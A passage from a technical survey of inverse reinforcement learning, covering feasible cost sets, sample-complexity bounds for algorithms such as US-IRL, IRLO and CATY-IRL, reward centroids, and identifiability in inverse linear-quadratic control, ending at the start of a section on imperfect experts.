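*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) treats the formula as a function from pairs $(V,A)$ to costs, called the reward mapping. If the entries of $V_h$ and $A_h$ can be as large as $H-h+1$ in absolute value, the mapping produces every feasible cost between −1 and 1, and also some larger feasible costs of size at most $3H$.

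The mapping depends on only two unknowns, the transition probabilities and the list of actions that the expert uses in each state. A learner can estimate both from data and insert the estimates into the formula to get an estimated set $\hat{\mathcal C}$, with one cost for each pair $(V,A)$.

### From errors in the dynamics to errors in the set

Metelli and colleagues measure the error of the estimate by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true set of feasible costs. The two sets are within η of each other if every cost in either set is within η of some cost in the other, where the distance between two costs is the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. A small Hausdorff distance therefore means that every feasible cost is close to an estimated one and that the estimated set contains no cost far from feasible.

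The proof that good estimates give a good set pairs up costs that share the same $V$ and $A$. Take a feasible cost $c$, find its $V$ and $A$, and insert them into the formula with the estimated dynamics $\hat P$ and the estimated expert $\hat\pi^E$. The new cost $\tilde c$ differs from $c$ in each entry by at most

$$(H-h+1)\Big(\big|\mathbf 1\{\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\}-\mathbf 1\{\hat\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\}\big|+\|P_h(\cdot|s,a)-\hat P_h(\cdot|s,a)\|_1\Big).$$

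Let $\varrho$ be the largest value of this expression. Entries of $\tilde c$ may fall outside the range from −1 to 1, but by at most $\varrho$, so dividing $\tilde c$ by $1+\varrho$ brings them back without changing which policies are optimal. The division can move the entries further from $c$, but the final distance is at most $2\varrho/(1+\varrho)$. Repeating the argument with the true and estimated problems swapped bounds the other half of the Hausdorff distance.

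The bound depends on whether the expert ever takes each action, because any action it takes must be optimal, but not on the exact probabilities with which it mixes actions. A single wrong indicator of whether the expert takes an action makes $\varrho$ at least 1. For a deterministic expert, one query per state and step reveals the action it takes. For a stochastic expert, one usually assumes a minimum probability for every action it uses, and the number of queries then grows with the inverse of that probability.

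The argument also relies on letting costs depend on actions. Metelli and colleagues show why with a two-step problem. The expert's action leads to state $G$ with probability $1/2+\varepsilon/4$ and otherwise to $B$, while the other action leads to each with probability 1/2. Let the true cost be −1 in $G$ and 1 in $B$, and suppose the learner estimates the expert's probability of reaching $G$ as $1/2-\varepsilon/4$. The expert now seems to prefer $B$, so a state-only cost is feasible only if it is no higher in $B$ than in $G$. The nearest such cost to the truth is zero in both states, at distance 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If costs may depend on actions, the learner can keep −1 and 1 and add $\varepsilon/2$ to the cost of the other action. Metelli and colleagues give similar examples for costs that must stay the same at every step and for costs with a fixed minimum margin. The theory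 therefore doesn't cover the state-only costs and margins of Komanduru and Honorio's method.

### How many samples the set requires

In the easiest setting, the learner can ask for a sample of the next state from any state, action and step it likes. Metelli and colleagues' algorithm US-IRL samples all of them equally often until its confidence bounds are small enough. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, it brings the Hausdorff distance below ε with probability at least $1-\delta$ after a number of samples of order

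$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this order in the worst case. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$ in both bounds.

The two terms of the lower bound come from two hard problems. In the first, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action that the expert doesn't use, which is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. A cost that favours the good state can be feasible only if it penalises this action, so the learner has to identify the action, which produces the term $\log(1/\delta)$. The second problem has about $S$ possible next states, and each action the expert doesn't use makes some of them slightly more likely and others slightly less. There are exponentially many such patterns with clearly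 different feasible sets, and the learner has to tell them apart, which produces the term $S$.

This extra factor of $S$ comes from covering every cost at once. The 2021 paper by Metelli and coauthors needed only about $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples for discounted problems, and Lindner and colleagues needed about $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories without access to a simulator. Both fixed the costs for comparison in advance, so the learner has to estimate the average of only one function $V$ over next states, and the accuracy of that estimate does not depend on the number of next states. The Hausdorff distance depends on the worst $V$, so the learner must estimate the whole distribution over next states. Zhao and colleagues add that Lindner and colleagues' criterion can indicate perfect recovery even when the estimated set is far from the true one, because it does not properly account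 for the estimated transitions.

The lower and upper bounds have the same order, but their constants differ greatly. For a 5×5 grid with four actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the explicit lower bound is about 530,000 samples and the upper bound is about 216 billion. An error of 0.1 per entry is also not especially small, because over 20 steps it can change a policy's total cost by 2. A policy that is optimal for a cost in the estimated set can therefore have a regret of up to 4 under the nearby true cost, where the largest possible regret is 40.

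### Learning from a fixed dataset

Often the learner cannot ask for samples and has only recorded trajectories. Zhao and colleagues designed the algorithm Reward Learning with Pessimism for this case. They compare the costs that the true and estimated mappings give for each pair $(V,A)$, measure the difference in value along the path of a chosen policy, and take the largest difference over all pairs. For the same underlying distance between costs, this comparison is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance.

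They also found a condition under which it is safe to plan with an estimated cost, and it involves the accuracy of the estimate on only one policy. In the version for the expert's policy, $\hat c$ must be at least as large as $c_{\text{true}}$ in every entry, and its total for the expert must be at most η too high. If the expert is optimal for the true cost and $\pi$ is ε-optimal for $\hat c$, then

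$$\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)\le\rho_{\hat c}(\pi)\le\rho_{\hat c}(\pi_E)+\varepsilon\le\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E)+\eta+\varepsilon .$$

This is claim (c) with $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+\eta$, and it shows why pessimism helps. Overstating the cost of unfamiliar actions is harmless as long as the expert's own cost stays accurate. In the one-state problem with options A, B and C, if A is known to cost 0, the cost $(0,1,1)$ meets both conditions for every possible true cost between 0 and 1. But the algorithm meets them only for the true cost that has the same $V$ and $A$ as the estimate.

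Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, report that the algorithm needs about $H^4S^2C^\star/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C^\star$ measures how much more often the evaluated policy visits state-action pairs than the policy that collected the data. They object that the target is unrealistic, because it requires the expert to be optimal in every state, including states that no trajectory reaches. Suppose that at every step the data miss at least one state, and a cautious learner keeps only costs that are feasible whatever happens there. After the first step, these costs must be the same for all of the expert's actions and at least as high for any other action, which makes them little more than policy-encoding costs.

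Lazzati and colleagues therefore require optimality only from the starting state. Even then, missing data leave the feasible set undetermined, so they estimate two sets that bracket it. The inner set contains the costs that make the expert optimal under every transition law the data cannot rule out, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. They prove that no tighter bracket is learnable. The trajectories come from the expert and from a separate behaviour policy that may explore more. Let $Z$ be the number of state-action-step combinations that the behaviour policy reaches, and let $S_{\max}$ be the largest number of states it reaches at any one step. Their algorithm IRLO needs about

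$$\frac{H^3Z}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\Big(S_{\max}+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

behaviour trajectories, plus enough to see every reachable combination at least once. The number of expert trajectories does not depend on ε, because the learner only has to see each state on the expert's path once. Lazzati and colleagues did not prove a lower bound for the offline problem. Zhao and colleagues did for theirs, and describe their algorithm as nearly optimal, but Lazzati and colleagues note that this lower bound does not depend on δ and so is not tight.

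A second algorithm, PIRLO, shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one to allow for sampling error. With high probability, every cost in its inner set makes the expert exactly optimal, however little data there is. PIRLO needs additional trajectories, of order $H^6/\varepsilon^2$ divided by the lowest frequency with which the behaviour policy visits any of the expert's state-action pairs. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO as a sanity check that sorts proposed costs into feasible, infeasible and undecided, and tried this on highway driving data. Passing the check doesn't make a cost safe to optimise, since the zero cost always belongs to the inner set.

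With expert data alone, no action can have a lower cost than the expert's in a state the expert visits. This restriction is behind the "bitter lesson", and exploration loosens it. If the learner knows where an unused action leads, and that action's next-state probabilities differ from those of the expert's action, some cost function in the inner set gives the unused action a lower immediate cost. Under that cost function, the expert accepts a higher immediate cost in exchange for lower future costs, a preference that a copied policy cannot express.

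### A close partner for every true cost

Suppose a learner has brought the Hausdorff distance down to η. Whatever the true cost is, the estimated set contains some $\hat c$ whose entries are all within η of it. No policy's total cost differs by more than $H\eta$ between the two, so this $\hat c$ satisfies claim (c) with

$$f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+2H\eta .$$

That is an excellent guarantee, but it applies to a different $\hat c$ for each possible true cost.

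More data cannot help the user choose a cost from the set. In the one-state problem, even a perfect learner (η = 0) returns a set that contains both the true cost and the unsafe cost $(0,1,0)$. The Hausdorff distance measures how far the estimated set is from the true set and does not account for how far apart the costs within a set are.

Lazzati and colleagues reconcile such guarantees with their Proposition C.1 by reading the guarantees as holding for a single cost only if the $V$ and $A$ of the true cost are known. In the proof by pairing, the estimated cost close to $c_{\text{true}}$ is the one with the same $V$ and $A$, so picking it out requires knowing both.

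This is a lot to assume. By the performance difference lemma, the regret of any policy in the original environment is the expected sum of the penalties along its path,

$$\Delta_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h(s_h,a_h)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi^E_h(a_h|s_h)=0\}\Big].$$

A user who knew $A$ would therefore know the penalty for every departure from the expert, which demonstrations do not reveal. They could set $V=0$ and give the penalties to a planner as a cost. That cost would have the correct regret for every policy, and constructing it would not require estimating the transition probabilities. Estimating them is the demanding part of set estimation, but for planning in the original environment it determines only the shaping term, which does not affect regret when it uses the true dynamics. The user still has to solve the hard problem of choosing $A$.

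Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how their guarantee relates to a cost selected by a specific rule, such as maximum margin. An answer would require showing both that a small error in the set causes only a small change in the selected cost and that the cost the rule selects from the exact set is itself safe. The Hausdorff bound helps with the first requirement if the rule is continuous, but it does not help with the second. For a known deterministic expert, a rule that always takes $V=0$ and $A=1$ meets both requirements, but it returns the policy-encoding cost.

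### Why structure in the dynamics is not enough

The bounds for general finite problems grow with the number of states $S$, which makes them useless for very large problems. Reinforcement learning often avoids this by assuming a linear MDP, where costs and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. In their paper on large state spaces, Lazzati and colleagues prove that this assumption does not remove the dependence on $S$ when estimating the feasible set. Even a learner that can ask a deterministic expert for its action in any state needs on the order of $S$ queries.

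The proof uses two almost identical experts. The problem lasts one step, starts in a uniformly random state and has two actions. A single feature equals 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, so taking $a_1$ has cost $\theta$ and taking $a_2$ has cost 0. One expert takes $a_1$ in every state, which every $\theta\le 0$ explains. The other does the same except in one state $\bar s$, where it takes $a_2$. This also requires $\theta\ge 0$, so only $\theta=0$ remains. The two feasible sets are at distance 1 on the proof's normalised scale, and the learner can tell them apart only by finding $\bar s$, which takes on the order of $S$ queries.

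Requiring similar states to have similar features doesn't remove the barrier, because it doesn't connect the expert's action in one state with its action in the next. Assuming that the features of the expert's chosen actions vary smoothly does help. The learner can then query one state in each small region, but it still needs a query for every region. If the learner knows the expert's policy from the start, about $H^5d(d+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ exploratory trajectories are enough, and this number doesn't depend on $S$. But the resulting set contains infinitely many costs, so no program could write it out.

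The barrier arises because the feasible set contains only costs under which the expert is exactly optimal. Under the cost $\theta=-1$, the second expert makes a mistake only when it starts in $\bar s$, so its suboptimality is $1/S$. The feasible set excludes this cost, even though the expert is almost optimal under it when $S$ is large.

### Testing costs instead of listing them

Non-compatibility, the expert's suboptimality under a candidate cost, differs by only $1/S$ between these two experts. Lazzati and colleagues therefore classify candidate costs instead of describing the set of costs. Given a candidate cost and a threshold, they decide whether the cost's non-compatibility is below the threshold.

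The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without using the demonstrations, usually by reward-free exploration, which collects enough data to plan well for any cost supplied later. Given a candidate cost, it estimates the lowest achievable total from the exploration data and the expert's total from the demonstrations, then subtracts the first from the second. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the true value, the difference is within ε of the true non-compatibility. By accepting candidates whose estimated difference is at most ε, the algorithm then accepts every feasible cost, and every cost it accepts has a non-compatibility of at most 2ε.

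In linear MDPs this takes about $H^3d\log\frac1\delta/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^5d(d+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ exploratory trajectories. Neither number depends on $S$, and the learner doesn't need to know the expert's policy. In general finite problems, the number of exploratory trajectories is of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

if the candidate may be any cost, and the term $S$ disappears if there are only a few candidates, fixed in advance. Lazzati and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order in both cases. Similar reasoning gave them a better lower bound for reward-free exploration itself, larger than the previous one by up to a factor of $H$. They did not prove lower bounds for linear MDPs. Nor is the number of demonstrations known to be optimal, and they suggest that an existing estimator for deterministic experts could reduce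 it.

CATY-IRL's formula looks the same as US-IRL's, but it counts whole trajectories rather than single transitions, and its ε is the error in a total over $H$ steps rather than the error in each entry of a cost. Both formulas contain the extra $S$ because the learner must handle any cost.

A candidate cost with low non-compatibility can still be unsafe to optimise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds demonstrators of known suboptimality, whose behaviour can rule out further costs.

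### Averaging over the set

A user who wants one cost can also take the average of all feasible costs, called the centroid. The average depends on a prior, a probability distribution that sets the weight of each cost. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a closed-form expression for the centroid, up to rescaling, for any deterministic expert in any MDP. The proof reparametrizes the feasible set and integrates over the new parameters, which avoids sampling costs from the set.

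The centroid has a property that an arbitrary feasible cost lacks. Performance is linear in the cost, so a policy's performance under the average cost equals its average performance over all the costs. The expert is optimal for every feasible cost and therefore also for the centroid $\bar c$. Subtracting the expert's performance gives, for every policy,

$$\Delta_{\bar c}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{c}\big[\Delta_c(\pi)\big],$$

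where the expectation is over the prior on feasible costs. An ε-optimal policy for the centroid thus has an average regret of at most ε. This is claim (c) with $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon$, except that it holds on average over the possible true costs and not for each of them. By Markov's inequality, the costs under which the regret reaches $10\,\varepsilon$ have at most a tenth of the prior weight. The bound refers to the centroid on its original scale, so anyone who uses a rescaled formula has to rescale ε as well.

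In the one-state problem, suppose all costs in $[0,1]$ that make A optimal are equally likely. The centroid is then $(0.25,\,0.625,\,0.625)$, which is a shifted and scaled-down copy of $(0,1,1)$. Averaging leads back to the policy-encoding cost because this prior treats B and C alike. A prior that puts B's cost below C's would give a centroid with the same ordering, and a planner using it would choose B if A became unavailable. The expert's demonstrations contain no information about how B compares with C, so whether that choice is right depends on the prior.

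## Continuous states: a linear-programming bound and the linear-quadratic case

Taking the centroid uses a prior to reduce the feasible set to a single cost. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* computes a single cost without a prior, for problems with continuous states and actions. Kamoutsi and four co-authors wrote it for cases where the cost itself is of interest. Their theorems bound how suboptimal the expert is under the recovered cost, which is claim (b). The paper also contains a bound that looks like claim (c) but is vacuous. In the special case of linear dynamics with a quadratic cost, one can prove claim (c) by hand.

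### Optimality as an infinite linear program

States and actions now lie in closed, bounded sets, and both the cost and the transition law are Lipschitz. Finding the cheapest occupancy measure is still a linear program, but with infinitely many variables and constraints. Its dual maximises the average of a function $V$ over the starting states, subject to

$$A(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\,|\,s,a]-V(s)\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every }s\text{ and }a .$$

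Here $A$ is the penalty from the formula for feasible costs. The complementary-slackness test for an optimal expert also requires this penalty to be zero along the expert's path. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the test still holds in continuous spaces and for any expert, even one whose actions depend on the whole history.

They then relax both conditions. A cost is ε-feasible if some $V$ keeps every penalty above $-\varepsilon$ and keeps the expert's total discounted penalty below $\varepsilon$. Write $V_c(\pi)=\rho_c(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$ for the total discounted cost without the normalising factor. Along an optimal policy's path, penalties of $-\varepsilon$ can add up to at most $-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the expert's total exceeds the optimum by at most

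$$\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon .$$

The converse also holds, so ε-feasibility is claim (b) in another form.

### A bound for some consistent cost

The paper's Proposition 3.3 seems to go further. Let $\tilde\pi$ be an optimal policy for an ε-feasible recovered cost. Then

$$\inf_{c\,\in\,\mathcal C(\pi_E)}\big(V_c(\tilde\pi)-V_c(\pi_E)\big)\ \le\ \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon .$$

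For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 the right-hand side is 0.11, while total discounted costs can reach 10 if costs lie in $[0,1]$. Because of the infimum, the bound holds for some cost that explains the expert, which need not be the true one. It therefore doesn't guarantee low regret under the true cost for a policy that optimises the recovered cost.

The infimum also includes the zero cost, because the paper defines $\mathcal C(\pi_E)$ before it introduces any normalisation. Under the zero cost every policy has the same total cost, so the left-hand side is zero for any $\tilde\pi$, including the worst policy, and the bound is true but vacuous. The proof chooses $c(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')|s,a]$, which is the zero cost plus a shaping term.

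Later in the paper, Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude trivial costs by requiring the penalties to integrate to one over all state-action pairs. If the starting distribution covers the state space, this removes constant costs and costs obtained by shaping the zero cost. But the proposition still fails. Suppose $\tilde\pi$ and the expert are both deterministic and vary continuously with the state. The pairs they visit then lie on two thin surfaces, and some small ball of state-action pairs touches neither. A cost that is a smooth bump inside that ball and zero elsewhere can be scaled to integrate to one. Both policies have zero cost under it, so the infimum is again zero.

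The bump could also be recovered as the cost, because it satisfies the normalised conditions exactly, with ε = 0. Every policy that avoids the ball is optimal for it, so normalisation makes claim (b) less trivial but does not prove claim (c).

### Sampling the constraints

To make the problem solvable by computer, the method writes the cost as a weighted sum of $n_c$ chosen functions and $V$ as a weighted sum of $n_u$ others, with the absolute weights in each sum adding up to at most θ. It then finds the smallest ε for which the penalty conditions and the normalisation hold. This ε is zero if the true cost and its value function are exact combinations of the chosen functions. Otherwise it is at most a constant times their distance from the nearest combinations, so a large ε suggests that the user needs more functions.

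The program still has one constraint for every state-action pair. The scenario approach, a method from randomised optimisation, draws $N$ pairs at random and imposes only their constraints. The solution of a convex program with $n$ unknowns depends on at most $n$ of the sampled constraints, so the remaining samples act as a test on fresh data. If the solution violated the constraints on a region of probability $p$, it would be unlikely that all the samples had missed that region. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the violated region has probability at most $p$ once

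$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom Ni p^i(1-p)^{N-i}\le\delta .$$

The paper's test problem has nine cost functions, three value functions and ε as unknowns, so $n=13$. For $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, a standard upper bound on $N$ gives about 14,400 samples, and this number does not depend on the dimension.

The number of samples depends on the dimension because ε-feasibility rules out large violations everywhere, however rare they are. Penalties are Lipschitz, so a large violation at one point implies violations throughout a ball around it, and $p$ must be smaller than the probability of such a ball. In the test problem, the state and the action both range from −10 to 10. A ball of radius 0.1 in the corner of that square has probability 0.0000125, and ruling out violations throughout it takes about 25 million samples. With $d$ state and action coordinates, a ball's probability shrinks like its radius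 to the power $d$. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about $2^d$, which is 4 here and about two million for a robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle, a velocity and a torque. Dexter and colleagues' grid has the same problem with dimension.

Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that drawing the pairs from the expert's occupancy measure might scale better. Those samples would mostly test the constraints where the expert goes, but a planner using the cost may go elsewhere.

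When the learner has only demonstrations and a simulator, it also needs expert trajectories, in a number proportional to $\theta^2n_c\log(n_c/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$. With nine functions bounded by 1, θ = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 5.2 million demonstrations of 30 steps. (The program printed for this case replaces the integral constraint with weights that sum to one, although the proof still uses the integral.)

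The normalisation also sets a scale for ε. Over a region of volume $v$, the zero cost with a constant $V$ and a penalty of $1/v$ everywhere meets all the constraints once ε reaches $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)v}$. In the test problem, $v=400$ and γ = 0.99, so this threshold is 0.25, and the recovered cost is informative only if ε is well below it.

The test has dynamics $x'=-1.5x+a+\text{noise}$ and true cost $x^2+a^2$. Over 1,000 runs, the recovered cost was approximately feasible more often as $N$ grew, with far fewer samples than the theorem requires. The gap between the expert's total under the average recovered cost and the lowest achievable total also closed. Both measurements concern claim (b). The paper does not report the true cost of a policy optimised for the recovered cost.

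In this problem such a policy would probably do well because of the choice of functions. The nine cost functions are products of $1$, $x$ or $x^2$ with $1$, $a$ or $a^2$, and $V$ is quadratic. If we ignore the limits at ±10, an exact solution's penalty is therefore a polynomial of degree at most two in each of $x$ and $a$. It must also be nonnegative everywhere and zero on the expert's line $a=Kx$, so it is a constant multiple of $(a-Kx)^2$. The true cost has a penalty of the same form, so the recovered cost ranks policies exactly as the true cost does. However, its gaps are about 100,000 times smaller, because the penalties must integrate to one over a large square, so a planner needs a proportionally smaller tolerance.

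### A linear-quadratic problem by hand

The squared penalty is typical of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control engineering problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Suppose the state $x$ starts at 1, an action $u$ moves it to $x'=x+u$, and each step costs $qx^2+u^2$. Costs are not discounted, because a good controller drives the state to zero quickly enough to keep the total finite.

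Guess that the optimal total from state $x$ is $Px^2$. If $P^2=q(1+P)$, completing the square gives

$$qx^2+u^2+P(x+u)^2-Px^2=(1+P)(u+kx)^2,\qquad k=\frac{P}{1+P}.$$

Adding this up along a path that ends at zero makes the $P$ terms telescope, so that

$$\text{total cost}=P+(1+P)\sum_t(u_t+kx_t)^2 .$$

The optimal action is therefore $u=-kx$, where $k$ is the gain. The last term is the regret of any other policy. For $q=1$, the equation $P^2=1+P$ gives $P=1.6180$ and $k=0.618$.

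Inverse optimal control, as engineers call inverse reinforcement learning, goes the other way. Solving for the cost in terms of the gain gives $P=k/(1-k)$ and

$$q=\frac{k^2}{1-k}.$$

Suppose a learner estimates the gain as 0.60. It recovers $q=0.36/0.4=0.90$, an error of 10%. The optimal policy for this cost multiplies the state by 0.4 at every step, so its total under the true cost is

$$(1+0.36)\,(1+0.4^2+0.4^4+\dots)=\frac{1.36}{0.84}=1.6190 .$$

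The optimum is 1.6180, so a 10% error in the cost makes the policy only 0.06% worse. Regret depends on the square of the gain error, while the error in $q$ is about 5.9 times the gain error itself. Larger errors in $q$ are also surprisingly cheap, until $q$ gets close to zero:

| Recovered $q$ (true value 1) | Gain | Total under the true cost | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.916 | 1.852 | 14.5% |
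| 2 | 0.732 | 1.655 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.600 | 1.619 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.667 | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 2.296 | 42% |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The formula for the total also covers planners that are only approximately optimal. Let $\hat q$, $\hat P$ and $\hat k$ belong to the recovered cost, and let a policy's total under that cost be within ε of the optimum. Then $\sum(u_t+\hat kx_t)^2\le\varepsilon/(1+\hat P)$ and $\sum x_t^2\le(\hat P+\varepsilon)/\hat q$. Writing $u_t+kx_t$ as $(u_t+\hat kx_t)+(k-\hat k)x_t$ and applying the triangle inequality gives

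$$\sqrt{\text{regret}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{1+P}{1+\hat P}\,\varepsilon}\;+\;|k-\hat k|\,\sqrt{\frac{(1+P)(\hat P+\varepsilon)}{\hat q}} .$$

This is claim (c) for every near-optimal policy, including nonlinear ones. For $\hat q=0.90$ and ε = 0.01, the regret is at most 0.02.

The assumed form of the cost, $qx^2+u^2$, makes this possible. In general the demonstrations do not determine the size of the penalties, but here the gain fixes it at $1+P=1/(1-k)$. The cost $(u+0.618x)^2$, which merely encodes the expert's policy, also makes the expert optimal, but the assumed form excludes it because its expansion contains a product of $x$ and $u$.

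Recovering $q$ is much harder when the gain is close to 1. If the true $q$ is 50, the gain is 0.981. An estimated gain of 0.97 gives $q=31$, although the resulting policy is only 0.01% worse than the optimum. An estimated gain just above 1 gives a negative $q$, so no admissible cost makes that gain optimal, even though every gain between 0 and 2 drives the state to zero.

Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, prove that larger systems also have stabilising gains that are optimal for no standard quadratic cost. In their example, the control pushes only the first of two coordinates but the agent reacts only to the second. When estimation error makes an exact match impossible, they solve a convex problem for the cost that comes closest to satisfying the gain equation. They also allow costs with products of state and action,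 which makes every stabilising gain optimal for some cost. The paper does not discuss the drawback that this larger class again includes the policy-encoding cost $\|u-Kx\|^2$ for every gain matrix $K$.

### Why several cost matrices share one gain

With $n$ state coordinates and $m$ controls, the dynamics are $x'=Ax+Bu$ and the cost is $x^\top Qx+u^\top u$. The optimal total from $x$ is $x^\top Px$ for some matrix $P$, and the optimal action is $u=Kx$ with

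$$K=-(I+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA .$$

The gain depends on $P$ only through $B^\top P$. If there are fewer controls than state coordinates, some nonzero symmetric matrix $\Delta P$ satisfies $B^\top\Delta P=0$, and adding it to $P$ leaves the gain unchanged. The corresponding change in the cost is $\Delta Q=\Delta P-A^\top\Delta PA$. In *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, Zhang and Ringh (2023) prove that this is the only way two cost matrices can share a gain, provided $A$ is invertible and the changed $P$ and $Q$ remain positive semidefinite.

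Their example has two coordinates, which we can read as a velocity $x_1$ and a position $x_2$:

$$x_1'=x_1+u,\qquad x_2'=x_1+x_2 .$$

The expert's cost is $x_2^2+u^2$. For any α between 0 and 1, the cost $x_2^2+\alpha(x_1^2+2x_1x_2)+u^2$ has the same optimal gain, although its state matrix looks quite different. The state part of this second cost equals $(1-\alpha)x_2^2+\alpha(x_2')^2$, so it penalises the position partly at the start of a step and partly at the end. The change from the first cost to the second is potential shaping with a quadratic potential. The added term depends only on the state because the control cannot affect the position within a single step.

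Like any shaping, this is harmless in the original environment. Every stabilising policy has the same regret under all cost matrices that share the gain, which is claim (c) with $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon$. So if the control cost is known and the gain is exact, any consistent $Q$ is safe to optimise.

The gain is therefore the right thing to estimate. Zhang and Ringh construct a convex estimator from noisy observations of the state. They prove that the gain of the recovered cost converges to the expert's gain, even though the cost itself may not converge to the true one. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) reports similar results in simulations of systems with random jumps, where the learned cost weights differ from the expert's but the gains agree to within 0.016.

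Restricting the form of $Q$ can remove the ambiguity. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) reports accurate cost coefficients on 400 linear-quadratic test systems. $Q$ is diagonal in all of them, and with those dynamics any quadratic shaping that preserves the gain would add off-diagonal entries to $Q$.

### Finite horizons and unknown control costs

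A fixed end time also helps to identify the cost. Shaping over a finite horizon leaves a term that depends on the final state, so it is possible only if the terminal cost can change to absorb that term. Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, gave sufficient conditions for a unique cost over a finite horizon and proved that their estimate converges to it under noise. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) extended both results to costs that can be negative in some directions.

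*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) recovers the dynamics as well as the cost. The optimal gain $K(t)$ usually changes as the end of the horizon approaches, and the expert's trajectories reveal the closed-loop matrix $A-BK(t)$ at each moment. Comparing moments with different gains separates $A$ from $B$. To exclude shaping, the paper assumes that the terminal cost is a known multiple of $Q$, and it fixes the scale of the control cost $R$. It then bounds the error in the recovered matrices for noisy, sampled data. The bound is inversely proportional to an index minus an allowance for estimation error, where the index measures how strongly a change in the cost matrices affects the optimality conditions. The paper does not bound regret, which should be smaller because it again depends on the square of the gain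 error.

An unknown $R$ is a more serious problem than shaping. Take two independent copies of the scalar problem, with true cost $x_1^2+u_1^2+x_2^2+u_2^2$. Multiplying the second copy's costs by 0.01 leaves both gains at 0.618, so an optimal expert's demonstrations do not change. But a policy that uses a gain of 0.3 in the second copy is then suboptimal by only 0.005 under the recovered cost, while its true regret is 0.52. The slope of $f$ is therefore 100, and it grows without limit as the factor shrinks. Fixing the sum of the two control weights does not prevent this, and neither does using a finite horizon. Yu and colleagues' index is zero in the corresponding continuous-time problem.

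When the controls do interact, the data can determine their relative weights. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering all the cost matrices, including $R$, from the gain over the whole horizon. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) also treats both $Q$ and $R$ as unknown. Yu and colleagues credit that line of work with showing that terminal conditions or observations of the controls can improve recovery.

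### Experts who replan at every step

Many real controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first action and then plan again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) examines what can be learned about the cost from those first actions. If the cost has no linear terms, the policy is a single gain matrix with $mn$ entries, so the data cannot identify more than $mn$ unknown cost parameters.

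The demonstrations may also cover only some directions of the state space. All costs that reproduce the observed actions predict the same action at any linear combination of the observed states. At other states, the actions predicted by two such costs can differ by at most the norm of the difference between their gains times the state's distance from the span of the observed states. This matters for near-optimality because a disturbance can push the system in a direction the demonstrations don't cover.

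Jin and colleagues tested a recovered cost by changing the planning horizon. The expert planned 10 steps ahead in a system with two state coordinates and one control, and the learner saw eight of its actions without noise. The unknown symmetric matrix $Q$ has three free entries but the gain has only two, so the learner could not identify the cost, and its estimate was off by 0.24 in the Frobenius norm. They then predicted the expert's actions in 1,000 new states for shorter horizons. Planning with the recovered cost gave a mean error of 0.16 for a horizon of 4 and 0.38 for a horizon of 2. Reusing the expert's original gain gave errors of 0.70 and 1.86. The recovered cost therefore contained useful information that the copied policy lacked. Its predictions were still inexact because costs that share a gain at a horizon of 10 can have different gains at a horizon of 2.

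## Experts who choose better actions more often

Demonstrations alone don't determine the size of the penalties. Assuming a form for the cost determined it in the linear-quadratic problem, and an assumption about how the expert chooses can determine it in any finite problem. Suppose the expert sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the higher their cost. The learner can then estimate the penalties from how often the expert takes each action, instead of picking them.

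### A model of imperfect choice

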